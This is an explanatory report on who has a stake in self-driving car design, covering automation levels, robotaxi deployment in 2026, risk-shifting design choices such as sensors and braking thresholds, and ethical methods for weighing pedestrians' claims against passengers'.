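# Who has a stake in the design of self-driving cars: pedestrians, crash victims' families and safety groups

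## Self-driving cars and the people their design affects

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and, on some models, lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) detect lanes, signals, vehicles and people. Software predicts how the people and vehicles will move, then steers, brakes and accelerates. Manufacturers (here including software developers and taxi operators as well as carmakers) decide how these systems work long before a car reaches a public street.

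The main argument for building self-driving cars is safety. Nearly 40,000 people died in US traffic crashes in 2024, and Fung, Kilander and Shannon argue in *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) that automation could remove much of the human error behind those deaths. That would benefit pedestrians as well as riders. Automation could also let older and visually impaired people travel alone. But self-driving cars can also kill or injure non-occupants, people outside the vehicle who never chose to use one. Pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, whom road-safety specialists call vulnerable road users, are the most exposed because they have no vehicle body around them.

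### Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from the 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a standard the engineering body first issued in 2014. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere), two of which matter for most purposes.

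At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known of these driver-assistance systems. At Level 3, the system drives in limited conditions, and the human may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions without relying on a human to take over, which makes the vehicle a driverless car.

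PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public-education campaign, repeats SAE's wording. It tells readers "You are driving" when support features are on, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and "You are not driving" when automated features are on, even in the driver's seat. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, offers a simpler test, under which anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

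Consumers can buy partly automated cars, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates US vehicle safety, tells them that even the highest automation on sale needs their undivided attention. Driverless cars mostly reach the public as robotaxis, which passengers hail by app. Advertising obscures the difference between the two. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed the field in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* and concluded that most systems sold as "autonomous" were really Level 2 or Level 3.

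The distinction affects who is blamed. Suppose a car strikes a woman on a crossing at night. If a driver-assistance system was steering, the person at the wheel was still supposed to watch the road, and the police, the insurers and the manufacturer's lawyers can all look first at that person. NHTSA describes the driver at Levels 0 to 2 as "fully responsible" for driving. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' US trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", so the duty holds even when the system fails without alerting them. The woman can still argue that the design made inattention likely, and a court may divide the fault, but she has to overcome the ready explanation that the driver wasn't watching the road.

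If the car was driverless, the passenger had no more control than a passenger in an ordinary taxi, so the questions go to the company about its sensors, software, maintenance and remote staff. In California, Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per hundred rides, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

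The woman's injuries are the same in both cases, but who pays differs, and that affects who has a reason to change the design. A manufacturer that can attribute a death to an inattentive driver has less reason to change it than one with no driver to blame.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American driverless ride service. In *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, Hong (2026) counted 15 US cities with the service in late October and 15 more on the company's list. Passengers took 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day.

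Tesla started later and is growing fast. It opened a supervised robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and began carrying the public there without a safety monitor in January 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper report *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026). By early November the service covered eight cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (界面新闻, 2026).

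In early June, 42 Tesla robotaxis and 577 Waymos were registered in Texas. By 17 November, there were 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). A registered car does not necessarily carry passengers, and in June only about 20 Teslas were operating without supervision. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo by August, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's total included supervised driving.

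Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, is the largest programme in China in these figures. It had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and logged about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The 30 cities include some where the cars are only being tested, so the number is not comparable with Waymo's 15. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California alone in the same quarter.

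In the California figures, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of the miles, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Over those roughly 16 million miles in three months, all the danger from the driving fell on people outside the car. Hubbard suggests several possible causes for the increase, including a fleet that has grown faster than demand.

### Six design decisions

Here, a design decision is a choice that changes who bears risk, whether it concerns a car's sensors, software, operating limits, driver monitoring, crash data or name. Engineers and executives make most of these choices months or years before a crash, so they know that a bad choice will hurt some people but cannot know which ones. Ethicists call these people statistical victims, and a company can neglect them more easily than people it can identify.

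The choice of sensors is the most public of the six. Waymo uses lidar and detailed maps prepared in advance. Tesla relies on cameras and less detailed maps, which makes each car cheaper, as analysts quoted by 刘 point out. Cheaper cars can mean lower fares and a larger service. But if cameras alone detect a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road later than lidar would, the cheaper design puts that pedestrian at greater risk.

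Self-driving software estimates the probability that each object it detects is a person, and engineers choose how high that probability must be before the car brakes hard. If the cameras pick up something pale and low beside the kerb, it may be a child or a plastic bag. To use illustrative figures, a car that brakes at 10 per cent will stop for a lot of bags, and each sudden stop endangers any motorcyclist behind. A car that waits for 60 per cent will ride more smoothly but will sometimes brake too late for a child. Passengers mainly notice how comfortable the ride is, while the worst outcomes of either setting fall on people outside the car.

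A self-driving car's operating domain is the set of places, road types, weather and hours in which the manufacturer designs it to drive and the authorities allow it to. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, all within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Everyone who walks or cycles in those districts now shares the road with the cars, even if they never ride in one. A manufacturer can also shrink the domain. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to return them at the end of July. During that time the cars posed no risk to other freeway drivers, but they stayed on slower streets, where more people walk.

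Driver monitoring matters in cars that a human must supervise. A camera facing the driver can detect that the driver is looking at a phone, which a steering wheel sensor would miss if the driver kept a hand on the rim. The manufacturer also chooses how the car responds to inattention, which could be with a chime, a gradual stop or a lockout for the rest of the trip. Strict monitoring irritates customers who paid for the automated driving feature, but it better protects people ahead of the car, such as a police officer standing beside a stopped vehicle.

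Designers can have a car save or overwrite its video, sensor readings and software state from the seconds before an impact. Injured survivors and bereaved families need that record most, because they have to show what the car did. Future victims also have an interest in it, because an undetected fault remains in cars on the road.

Companies also choose how much of the record to share, and the law only partly limits that choice. NHTSA has required crash reports for certain automated systems since 2021. According to Fung and colleagues, a 2025 amendment ended mandatory reports of minor property damage and let companies withhold the software type, the driving conditions and even the plain-language description of a crash as confidential business information. The three work at a Washington think tank that wants driverless cars to spread, so their complaint is harder to dismiss as hostility to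 the industry. California is stricter, requiring a report to its motor vehicle department within ten days of any collision involving an autonomous vehicle, whoever was at fault.

A driving system's name can also affect the safety of people outside the car. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". "Full Self-Driving" describes a driverless car, but "Supervised" means the driver must still watch the road. A buyer who acts only on the first part may look away, which also endangers any cyclist ahead. It is hard to say how much of a driver's inattention comes from the name and how much from months of uneventful trips.

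### Being affected and having influence

A stakeholder is a person or group that a decision affects, or that can affect the decision. The people affected are often not the people with influence. A pedestrian may be killed because of how a car's braking threshold is set but has almost no say in setting it, while an investor who risks only money has considerable say.

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, with PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street as lead lenders. It said it would spend the money on expansion, including more than 20 additional cities, so its investors and lenders helped decide which streets the cars would enter and how soon. Tesla's shareholders used their influence more directly by approving a pay package for the chief executive, Elon Musk, with targets that include a million robotaxis in operation and 10 million active subscriptions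 to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). These targets reward scale, and people who walk through the new service areas have no comparable way to influence the companies.

The people affected by the design of self-driving cars do have some influence, however. Fung and colleagues cite a survey in which 13 per cent of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them and 61 per cent would be afraid. They blame that distrust for a 2025 Senate bill that would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Public fear can therefore affect manufacturers through legislation, but it is more likely to determine whether the cars run at all than how late they brake.

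The parties also differ in when they can act. Investors and regulators can act before a car goes on the road, while injured people and bereaved families mostly gain their power, chiefly the power to sue, as a result of the harm.

| Party | What it stands to lose | What power it has |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants | Life and health, with little or no control in a driverless car | Can refuse to buy or ride; can complain as customers; can sue |
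| Pedestrians and cyclists | Life and health; ease in using the street | Votes and complaints; a lawsuit after an injury |
| Bereaved families | A relative, often an income, and a true account of the death | Lawsuits; public testimony; press attention |
| Injured survivors | Health, earnings, the cost of care | Lawsuits; first-hand evidence of the crash |
| Safety and consumer groups | Credibility, and progress on their cause | Tests and ratings; petitions to regulators; publicity |
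| Insurers | Money paid out in claims | Premiums, refusal of cover, large stores of claims data |
| Professional drivers | Jobs and wages; also safety, since they spend all day on the road | Unions; lobbying for laws that require a human operator |
| Emergency services | Time on the way to a fire or casualty; crew safety | Incident reports; standing with city and national politicians |
| Cities | Moving traffic, working bus routes, residents' trust | Permits in some places, only persuasion in others |
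| Regulators | Public confidence in their oversight | Permits, recalls, reporting rules, orders to stop |

Formal methods of finding stakeholders would divide some of these rows further. One person can also belong in several rows. A robotaxi passenger, for example, becomes a pedestrian on stepping out at the kerb. Formal power may also achieve little. Legislatures in California and Colorado passed bills to require human drivers in certain autonomous vehicles, but the governors vetoed them in 2024 and 2025 respectively.

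Official power also varies from place to place. Wuhan had been Apollo Go's showcase city for years, but in late March 2026 a number of its cars stalled there and the service stopped taking paid orders across the city. Regulators then told the industry to inspect itself, and several other companies slowed their expansion, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). In late November Apollo Go was still road-testing in one Wuhan district to prepare for a phased return.

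San Francisco has had similar trouble but has less power over robotaxis, because in California they are licensed by state agencies rather than cities. Waymo cars had snarled traffic on 4 July and malfunctioned during a power outage. Later in July the mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had previously promoted Waymo's growth, publicly backed a bill in Congress on how autonomous vehicles behave around first responders (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026). The city's transit and public safety officials also supported it.

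## How affected parties are identified

Passengers and pedestrians clearly have a stake in the design of a self-driving car. It is harder to identify people whom a design decision affects indirectly, or who do not know that anyone has made a decision about them. Ethicists and management scholars have developed several methods for finding such people, and an engineer can reach quite different answers depending on the method.

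The differences show in one design decision, how readily a car yields to someone waiting at a crosswalk. For example, a woman with a pushchair may be waiting at a marked crosswalk without traffic lights on a two-lane street as a robotaxi approaches. As with hard braking, engineers have already chosen a threshold, in this case how likely she must be to step out before the car slows. They have also chosen how long the car waits after stopping and whether it may creep forward while it waits. A car that yields readily will also stop for people who are only waiting for a friend, which delays its passengers. A car that yields less readily will sometimes drive past her, and will brake later if she steps out.

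### A list of stakeholders: the death of Joshua Brown

Engineering ethics courses often teach through a real case and a checklist. *Tesla's Autopilot* (Jatavallabha, 2024), a paper that grew out of such a course, applies a seven-step method from the Online Ethics website. The analyst states the problem, gathers the facts, identifies the stakeholders, lists options, tests them, makes a tentative choice, and then makes a final one.

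Joshua Brown died on 7 May 2016 while travelling east on US-27A, a divided highway in northern Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. An oncoming tractor-trailer turned left in front of him. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor Brown detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and nobody braked. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The car then ran off the road and hit two fences and a power pole. Tesla said this was the first known death in over 130 million Autopilot miles, compared with one in every 94 million miles on US roads generally. A single death is far too few to establish a rate, though Jatavallabha calls the contrast remarkable.

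Jatavallabha's list of stakeholders starts with Tesla, its investors, Autopilot's users, the wider public, lawmakers and regulators, and rival companies. It then includes Brown's family and the victims of other Autopilot crashes, who provide "a human face", followed by advocacy groups for consumer rights, technology ethics and road safety, and finally pedestrians. The list omits the truck driver, who was directly involved in the crash.

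Jatavallabha then offers five things Tesla could do:

1. Train and test users before they can switch Autopilot on.
2. Confine Autopilot to suitable roads by geofencing.
3. Monitor drivers with cameras and a neural network that recognises inattention.
4. Work on common standards with other companies and government agencies.
5. Give Autopilot users a channel for feedback.

Analysts put each option through eight tests. They consider how the choice would look in public, whom it would harm, whether it is defensible, and whether it would still seem right to someone who had changed places with the people it affects (the reversibility test). The other four concern virtue and the likely opinions of colleagues, a professional ethics committee and the company's ethics officer.

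Brown's family, the other victims, the advocacy groups and pedestrians play no part in any of the forty short assessments. Only Autopilot users may use the feedback channel. The partners in standard-setting are carmakers, technology firms and agencies, but no safety groups. In the reversibility test, Jatavallabha imagines being a Tesla customer but never someone in front of the car. Pedestrians come up again only in a technical passage, as objects that a neural network has to recognise.

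Jatavallabha's final recommendation is better user education plus driver monitoring. It would be the same without the four parties on the list, though taking them seriously might have changed it. Confining Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic would have kept it off the highway where Brown died and off every street with a crosswalk. Jatavallabha rates that option well for safety but notes that some users would resent the limit, and does not include it in the final recommendation.

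Even a bare list of affected parties is useful. A company that has listed pedestrians cannot later claim it never thought of them, and a reader can check the recommendation against the list. But the list affects the decision only if the analyst applies at least one test to each party. In the crosswalk example, the analyst would apply the reversibility test by asking whether the decision would still seem acceptable to the woman at the kerb with the pushchair, and would count harm to her separately from inconvenience to the passenger.

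### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Management scholars have an explanation for why some parties are listed as stakeholders but get no further attention. In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), Mitchell, Agle and Wood used R. Edward Freeman's broad 1984 definition of stakeholders as parties that affect an organization or are affected by it, and sorted them by three attributes.

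Power is the ability to make the company do something it would not otherwise do, whether by force, money or symbolic means such as public esteem. Legitimacy is a general perception that a party's conduct or claim is proper by society's standards. A claim is urgent when the party cannot accept delay and the matter is critically important to it.

Combinations of power, legitimacy and urgency produce seven classes of stakeholder. A party with only power is dormant, one with only legitimacy is discretionary, and one with only urgency is demanding. Power and legitimacy together make a dominant stakeholder, legitimacy and urgency a dependent one, and power and urgency a dangerous one. A definitive stakeholder has all three. Mitchell and colleagues propose that managers give a claim more priority the more of these attributes they believe the claimant has, so a mistaken belief affects priority as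 much as a correct one.

A woman waiting at a marked crosswalk has a legitimate claim, since drivers generally have to give way to her, and for a few seconds the claim is also urgent. She has no power over the company, so she is a dependent stakeholder. But managers approve the car's settings months before she arrives, when she is a statistical victim and nobody is pressing an urgent claim for her. That puts her in the discretionary class, along with the recipients of corporate charity. Mitchell and colleagues write that managers are under "absolutely no pressure" to deal with such stakeholders.

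Passengers rank much higher. They have power because they pay fares and can switch to another company, and a run of complaints about slow trips makes their claim urgent. A regulator has power and legitimacy from the start. A bereaved family has a legitimate and urgent claim, and gains power through a lawsuit or a newspaper story. So a manager who followed the ranking would hear first from people who want the car to yield less, and would mostly not hear from people who want it to yield more until after a death.

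People can also have a serious claim without knowing it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living beside a nuclear plant that is about to melt down. A milder example is residents of a district where an overnight software update has made self-driving taxis wait slightly less before proceeding. Because affected people may not know they have a claim, urgency is a poor guide to who has a stake, though it is a reasonable guide to which complaints a company should answer first.

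Mitchell and colleagues present their theory of priority as a description of what managers do, not as an argument that managers should favour one class over another. Following it as advice would make the neglect of pedestrians a policy, but a safety group can use it to identify which attribute is missing. Hardly anyone disputes that pedestrians have a legitimate interest in crossing the road safely. They lack power, so a vote at a permit hearing would probably help them more than another leaflet about their vulnerability.

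### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed in computing, is a way of attending to human values while engineers are still designing a system. It sorts people by their contact with the system instead of their influence on the company. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. With a hospital's records software, the doctors are direct stakeholders and most patients are indirect ones. The labels apply to roles, so a doctor who is also a patient at the hospital is both.

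This helps non-occupants, because a designer who follows the method has to look for non-users from the start, whether or not they can hurt the company. At the crosswalk, the indirect stakeholders include the child in the pushchair, the driver behind the taxi, the passengers on the bus behind that driver, and an old man who now takes a longer route because the cars make him nervous. They also include the families of anyone the car might kill, if the designer traces the effects that far.

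A pedestrian waiting to cross is hard to classify as a direct or indirect stakeholder. She is not a customer, but she interacts with the car at least as much as the passenger does, and probably more. She watches its speed, tries to work out whether it has detected her, and may wave it on or put a foot in the road to see what happens. Her classification affects testing. Engineers who treat her as a user will test the car's behaviour with people like her, as they would test an app on its customers, while those who treat her as a bystander may be satisfied with an estimate of how often the car will hit her.

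Work that draws on Friedman's approach does not always identify affected people in that much detail. *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* (Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione, 2021) uses her writings and several sets of ethical guidelines to compile issues for the whole industry, including safety, privacy, accountability and stakeholders' interests. The researchers discussed their findings with software engineers, interaction designers, two philosophers, a practitioner from a company involved in making self-driving vehicles, and visitors to a science festival in Gothenburg. Most papers of this kind involve less consultation. But the visitors were reacting to existing findings, and an engineer cannot learn from a category as broad as "the general public" what a wheelchair user needs from a car at a kerb.

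### Who runs the risk, who benefits and who decides

In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, Hermansson and Hansson (2007) sort people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make decisions about it. One person can have more than one of these roles. Hermansson and Hansson derive seven questions from how the roles relate, including whether the people exposed to the risk share in the benefit, whether they have a say in the decision, and whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure.

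*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns the idea into a procedure. The analyst assigns the three roles, classifies them in more detail, and picks out the ethically troubling combinations. The analyst then deliberates on those combinations, partly by weighing risk against benefit for each individual.

At the crosswalk, the risks, benefits and decisions fall mostly to different people. The woman bears most of the physical risk, gains little from a quicker taxi and makes none of the decisions. The passenger gets a quicker trip at a small risk, mainly of a sudden stop or being hit from behind. The company's managers make the decisions and benefit from them but bear no physical risk. Hansson's second step should identify people like the managers, who decide and benefit without bearing the risk.

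Like the managers, a human driver who refuses to yield decides and benefits while someone else bears the risk. Automation did not create this arrangement, but it changed who decides and how many people each decision affects. The driver can see the pedestrian's face, and the police may stop him. The manager works in an office, and one choice applies to every crosswalk in the service area.

Some pedestrians do benefit, of course. A blind man may take a driverless taxi to hospital on Monday and cross in front of one on foot for the rest of the week. His neighbour who never rides has the same exposure and no such benefit. An average for the city would hide the difference between them, which is why it helps that Hansson weighs risk and benefit person by person. (How much weight each claim deserves is a separate question.)

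Bereaved families do not fit the scheme well. They risk losing a relative rather than being injured, so an analyst who counts only injuries will leave them out. Safety groups normally hold none of the three roles.

### The whole street system

The discussion so far considers one woman and one taxi, which is misleading when the same software drives a whole fleet. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller have argued that ethicists spend too much time on the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, and too little on the transport system. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety* (2019) extends their argument to cyclists, motorcyclists, scooter riders, infrastructure, traffic law and public transport.

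The level of analysis affects which losses get noticed. Suppose a taxi stops needlessly twenty times an hour and loses six seconds each time. A passenger may not notice the two minutes lost each hour, but across 1,000 taxis working fifteen hours a day they add up to 500 hours of lost driving a day, which a finance department will notice. Pedestrians also lose seconds when the cars do not stop, but this lost time is spread over thousands of people and appears in no company's accounts.

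Pedestrians also adapt to how automated cars behave. If they learn that one company's taxis always stop, some will cross wherever they like, and the buses behind will slow down. If they then step out in front of another company's car, or a human driver, they may get hit. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, list crosswalks with limited visibility among the everyday situations that are hard for automated cars, partly because the programming applies to a large fleet. They note that safety there depends on companies coordinating their technical approaches, and it is unclear what would lead competitors to do so.

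Borenstein and colleagues worry most that responsibility will shift to people outside the car. They cite the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, whose advice to pedestrians was "Please be lawful and please be considerate", and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who objected that the industry had promised to end traffic deaths without first retraining everybody else. They see the same shift in proposals for cyclists and pedestrians to carry electronic beacons that cars can detect. People would have to buy the devices and remember to wear them, and visitors from another city might not have one. If designers came to rely on beacons, anyone without one could be in more danger than before. At a crosswalk, a car might respond to a pedestrian with a working beacon but leave another, whose battery is flat, waiting.

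An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to Borenstein and colleagues, people blamed Herzberg first, then the safety driver, and only later the technology.

The system view also includes alternatives to the robotaxi, such as automated buses and trains, which Borenstein and colleagues think the industry and its critics have neglected. In the journal version of the paper, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020) add that private cars make non-occupants harder to protect because there are more vehicles and less central control over them. On this view, bus passengers and cyclists whose routes the taxis have started to use also have a stake in the crosswalk decision.

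The weakness is that almost everyone counts as an affected party. The 2019 paper ends with eight unranked open questions, such as who is primarily responsible for non-occupants' safety and how far non-occupants should have to adapt. The paper would give an engineer a better sense of the problem but not a number for a yielding threshold. It also offers little to bereaved families. It opens with Herzberg's death but leaves her relatives out of the analysis.

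### Asking drivers and pedestrians

An analyst can apply any of these methods without leaving the office, but will then find only the people and worries they can imagine. When applied to the crosswalk, none of the methods identified the taxi driver whose job the car has taken, because the decision to replace the driver comes before the decision about yielding. Yet professional drivers have more practice than almost anyone at judging whether people on the kerb are about to cross.

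Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues interviewed nine drivers between December 2019 and March 2020 for *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Four were truck drivers, and five, mostly students, drove for Uber or Lyft. Each had at least two years of paid driving experience, and the interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The researchers checked five claims from an earlier study of experts against the drivers' answers.

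The drivers broadly agreed that the technology would change transport and that employers should be candid about it. They disagreed on whether retraining would be manageable and who should deal with the consequences. They rejected the experts' suggestion that driving is unsatisfying work whose disappearance might be a good thing. One Uber driver said that doing it full-time in one's thirties would be "an unimaginable hell", but he enjoyed it as a student job.

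Several brought up pedestrians. The same Uber driver thought human intuition was better at dealing with people who run into the road. He suspected that Waymo had chosen to test in Scottsdale, Arizona, because its streets form a grid and the heat keeps pedestrians and cyclists indoors. A trucker expected automation to come first to interstate highways, where there are no pedestrians. Another trucker complained about rules written by people "who have never been in the truck".

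Dubljević and colleagues defend the small sample by citing research in which six interviews revealed about 80 per cent of the themes. A small sample may capture most of the range of opinion, but it doesn't show how common each opinion is, so nine people are too few to support their verdict that the interviews "disconfirm" the experts. The sample also presumably missed people who hated the work and had left it. Almost all the drivers wrongly thought automation was at least ten years away, but robotaxis spread across US cities in under seven.

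Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and justice conflicts in the age of connected and automated vehicles*, also interviewed pedestrians. They spoke to 30 people in Brisbane, Australia, between February and April 2023. Eighteen described themselves mainly as car drivers, and the other twelve, who walked on 6.5 days a week on average, mainly as pedestrians. The interviewers described a privately owned car that drives itself everywhere and asked how it would affect safety and fairness.

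Most participants in both groups liked the idea of self-driving cars. They expected fewer human errors and more independence for older and disabled people. The pedestrians were more doubtful that the cars would benefit them. One thought the cars would be harder to deal with because their designers "don't consider much about the pedestrian". Another wanted tests limited to small areas where they would have little effect on pedestrians. Both groups said that the city's roads already favoured cars, and some feared that richer people would get exclusive lanes.

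One pedestrian asked whether there would be an emergency mechanism for stopping a car that was misbehaving. Somebody who thinks only about passengers would not come up with this question, because it concerns the people outside the car. It suggests that a woman at a crosswalk might want a way to keep a self-driving taxi stopped while she crosses, as well as a car that predicts her intentions well.

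The researchers acknowledge that the Brisbane results are limited because the participants came from one city, had similar incomes and backgrounds, and had never encountered the kind of car they were discussing. Some of what the study reports about disabled people also comes from participants talking about others, which the researchers encouraged. Neither set of interviews was designed to recruit people injured by an automated car or relatives of people killed by one.

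### What companies wrote about

Martinho and colleagues read companies' own publications to find out whether they share the concerns that outsiders raise in interviews. They collected 86 business and technical reports, covering the previous five years, from 29 of the 66 companies that held a California permit to test autonomous vehicles in June 2020. They read the reports for 21 ethical issues, then checked their findings with a keyword search.

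More companies discussed safety and cybersecurity than anything else. The common good and sustainability came next, followed by human oversight. No company's reports addressed hidden costs or fairness, non-discrimination and justice. Inclusion and social cohesion ranked fifth, but in documents for investors and customers that probably means access to the cars more than fair treatment of the people in front of them.

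Pedestrians appear in the reports mainly as people whom the car must avoid and whose trust the industry needs. Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology subsidiary, wrote that a car passing a parked vehicle should go slowly enough to stop for a child who runs out from behind it. This is a direct commitment to someone outside the car, and engineers can test it. Intel also proposed using a mathematical model to set the rules of fault in advance, and said its system would always brake in time unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". Such a rule determines who is to blame at a crosswalk, so pedestrians have an interest in how companies write it. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies were pursuing the design strategy with the lowest liability risk.

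The review describes 2020 and is incomplete. It includes no documents from more than half of the permit holders, and the researchers excluded blog posts and web articles because these might later disappear. A search for "fairness" would also miss a team's work on protecting wheelchair users if the team filed it under safety. Still, the review shows that a pedestrian could not have learned from these companies' formal reports how they distributed risk.

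The table sets out whom an analyst is likely to find, and to lose, with each approach.

| Approach | Parties it helps to find | Parties it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder list, as in Jatavallabha | Anyone the analyst thinks of, including bereaved families, safety groups and pedestrians | Anyone the analyst does not carry into the options and tests; in the Brown case, also the truck driver |
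| Power, legitimacy and urgency (Mitchell and colleagues) | Passengers, investors and regulators; bereaved families once they sue or reach the press | Pedestrians before a crash; residents who do not know that a setting has changed |
| Direct and indirect stakeholders (value sensitive design) | Pedestrians, other road users and bus passengers; families, if the designer follows the effects far enough | Safety groups, which speak for others and feel little effect themselves |
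| Three roles in a risk (Hermansson and Hansson) | Pedestrians who never ride; managers who gain from a risk that others run | Bereaved families, if only injuries count; safety groups |
| System-level analysis (Borenstein and colleagues) | Cyclists, scooter riders, public transport users and everyone whom a whole fleet affects | Bereaved families |
| Interviews (Dubljević and colleagues; Martínez-Buelvas and colleagues) | Professional drivers; pedestrians with practical worries that designers had not thought of | Injured survivors and bereaved families, unless researchers seek them out |
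| Companies' own reports (Martinho and colleagues) | Customers, investors and regulators; pedestrians as people to avoid hitting | Anyone whose complaint is about an unfair share of the risk |

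## How the claims of occupants and non-occupants are weighed

Knowing who a design decision affects leaves open how much each person's safety should count. Suppose a self-driving car is passing a man on foot on a narrow street with no pavement. It can hold its line and leave him little room, or move towards an oncoming car and add some risk for the people in both vehicles. Human drivers make this choice many times a day and hardly notice. A self-driving car relies on software that engineers wrote or trained beforehand, so somebody has already given a weight, deliberately or not, to the safety of the man, the car's passengers and the people in the oncoming car.

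### Consent, benefit and vulnerability

Passengers choose to get into a self-driving car, while the people it drives past have no say in meeting it. This difference in consent is limited, because few passengers know how risky a ride is, and anyone who walks along a street has in some sense accepted traffic. But pedestrians have accepted the traffic they know, with human drivers. Consent therefore strongly supports the demand that automation should not put pedestrians in more danger than human drivers do, and gives weaker support to the demand that a car should protect them better than it protects its passengers.

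Passengers also get the trip and the company gets the fare, but pedestrians gain only if the cars crash less often than human drivers would on comparable roads. If the cars are much safer, pedestrians benefit considerably without ever riding in one, but if they are only about as safe, pedestrians bear a risk for other people's convenience.

Pedestrians are more vulnerable than car occupants partly because of physics. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a car is so much heavier than a person that it loses no speed on hitting one, while the person takes on the car's speed. In a collision at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's speed therefore changes suddenly by 30 km/h and the passengers' speed does not change. Drawing on crash research, the paper counts the injury risk as severe above a speed change of 25 km/h for a pedestrian, 28 km/h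 for a belted car occupant in a head-on crash, and 20 km/h for an occupant in a crash on the driver's side. These limits are close together, though they rest on different injury scales, so the pedestrian's main disadvantage is absorbing nearly all of the impact.

An oncoming driver's claim is hard to weigh. She never agreed to encounter the self-driving car and gains nothing from its trip, so on consent and benefit her claim is as strong as a pedestrian's. But her car's steel body, seat belt and airbags protect her. A manufacturer that moves its car away from pedestrians in a way that increases the risk to her is relying only on the pedestrians' greater vulnerability to justify that choice.

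### What a manufacturer owes its passengers

Evans and colleagues want the passenger's special tie to the car to count as one factor among several, and reject the idea that only the passenger matters. They suggest that she may see the car as acting on her behalf, and so expect it to favour her and her family. Few people would condemn a mother who swerved to save her own children, and on this view the car she paid for should do the same. But she can only give the car permissions she has herself, so if she may not drive onto the pavement to save herself, she may not have the car do it for her.

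There is also a commercial argument for putting passengers first, summarised in *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025). If buyers refuse cars that might sacrifice them, fewer people will give up driving, and more will die than if the cars had prioritised their passengers. This holds only if the cars are much safer than human drivers and buyers do refuse them. A survey of 460 people cited in the paper gives some support for the second condition. Respondents were reluctant to sacrifice themselves to save five others, though they accepted saving the greater number when only pedestrians were at risk. Robotaxi passengers have less reason to study such rules than car buyers, so the argument is probably weaker for taxis.

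Another objection is that all lives have equal worth, and counting harm to a pedestrian at one and a half times harm to a passenger looks like valuing the pedestrian's life more. A defender can answer that the weight applies to risk and not to lives. Adding a small risk to someone who already bears a large one may be worse than adding it to someone who is nearly safe, even if both people matter equally.

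### Two crashes and 46 experts

Many people also think a pedestrian who breaks traffic rules has a weaker claim. Milford and colleagues explored this and other reasons in interviews with 46 people who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing such vehicles, ten had a more general background in AI or automation, and three worked for regulators.

The interviewers described two crashes. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls into the road, and the car must either crash into it and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each expert chose, the interviewers added people, altered ages or put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road to find out what would change the expert's mind. Thirteen experts kept their answers in both cases and eight changed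 both. Six changed only their answer about the two pedestrians, and two changed only their answer about the boulder. Eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and six gave evasive answers.

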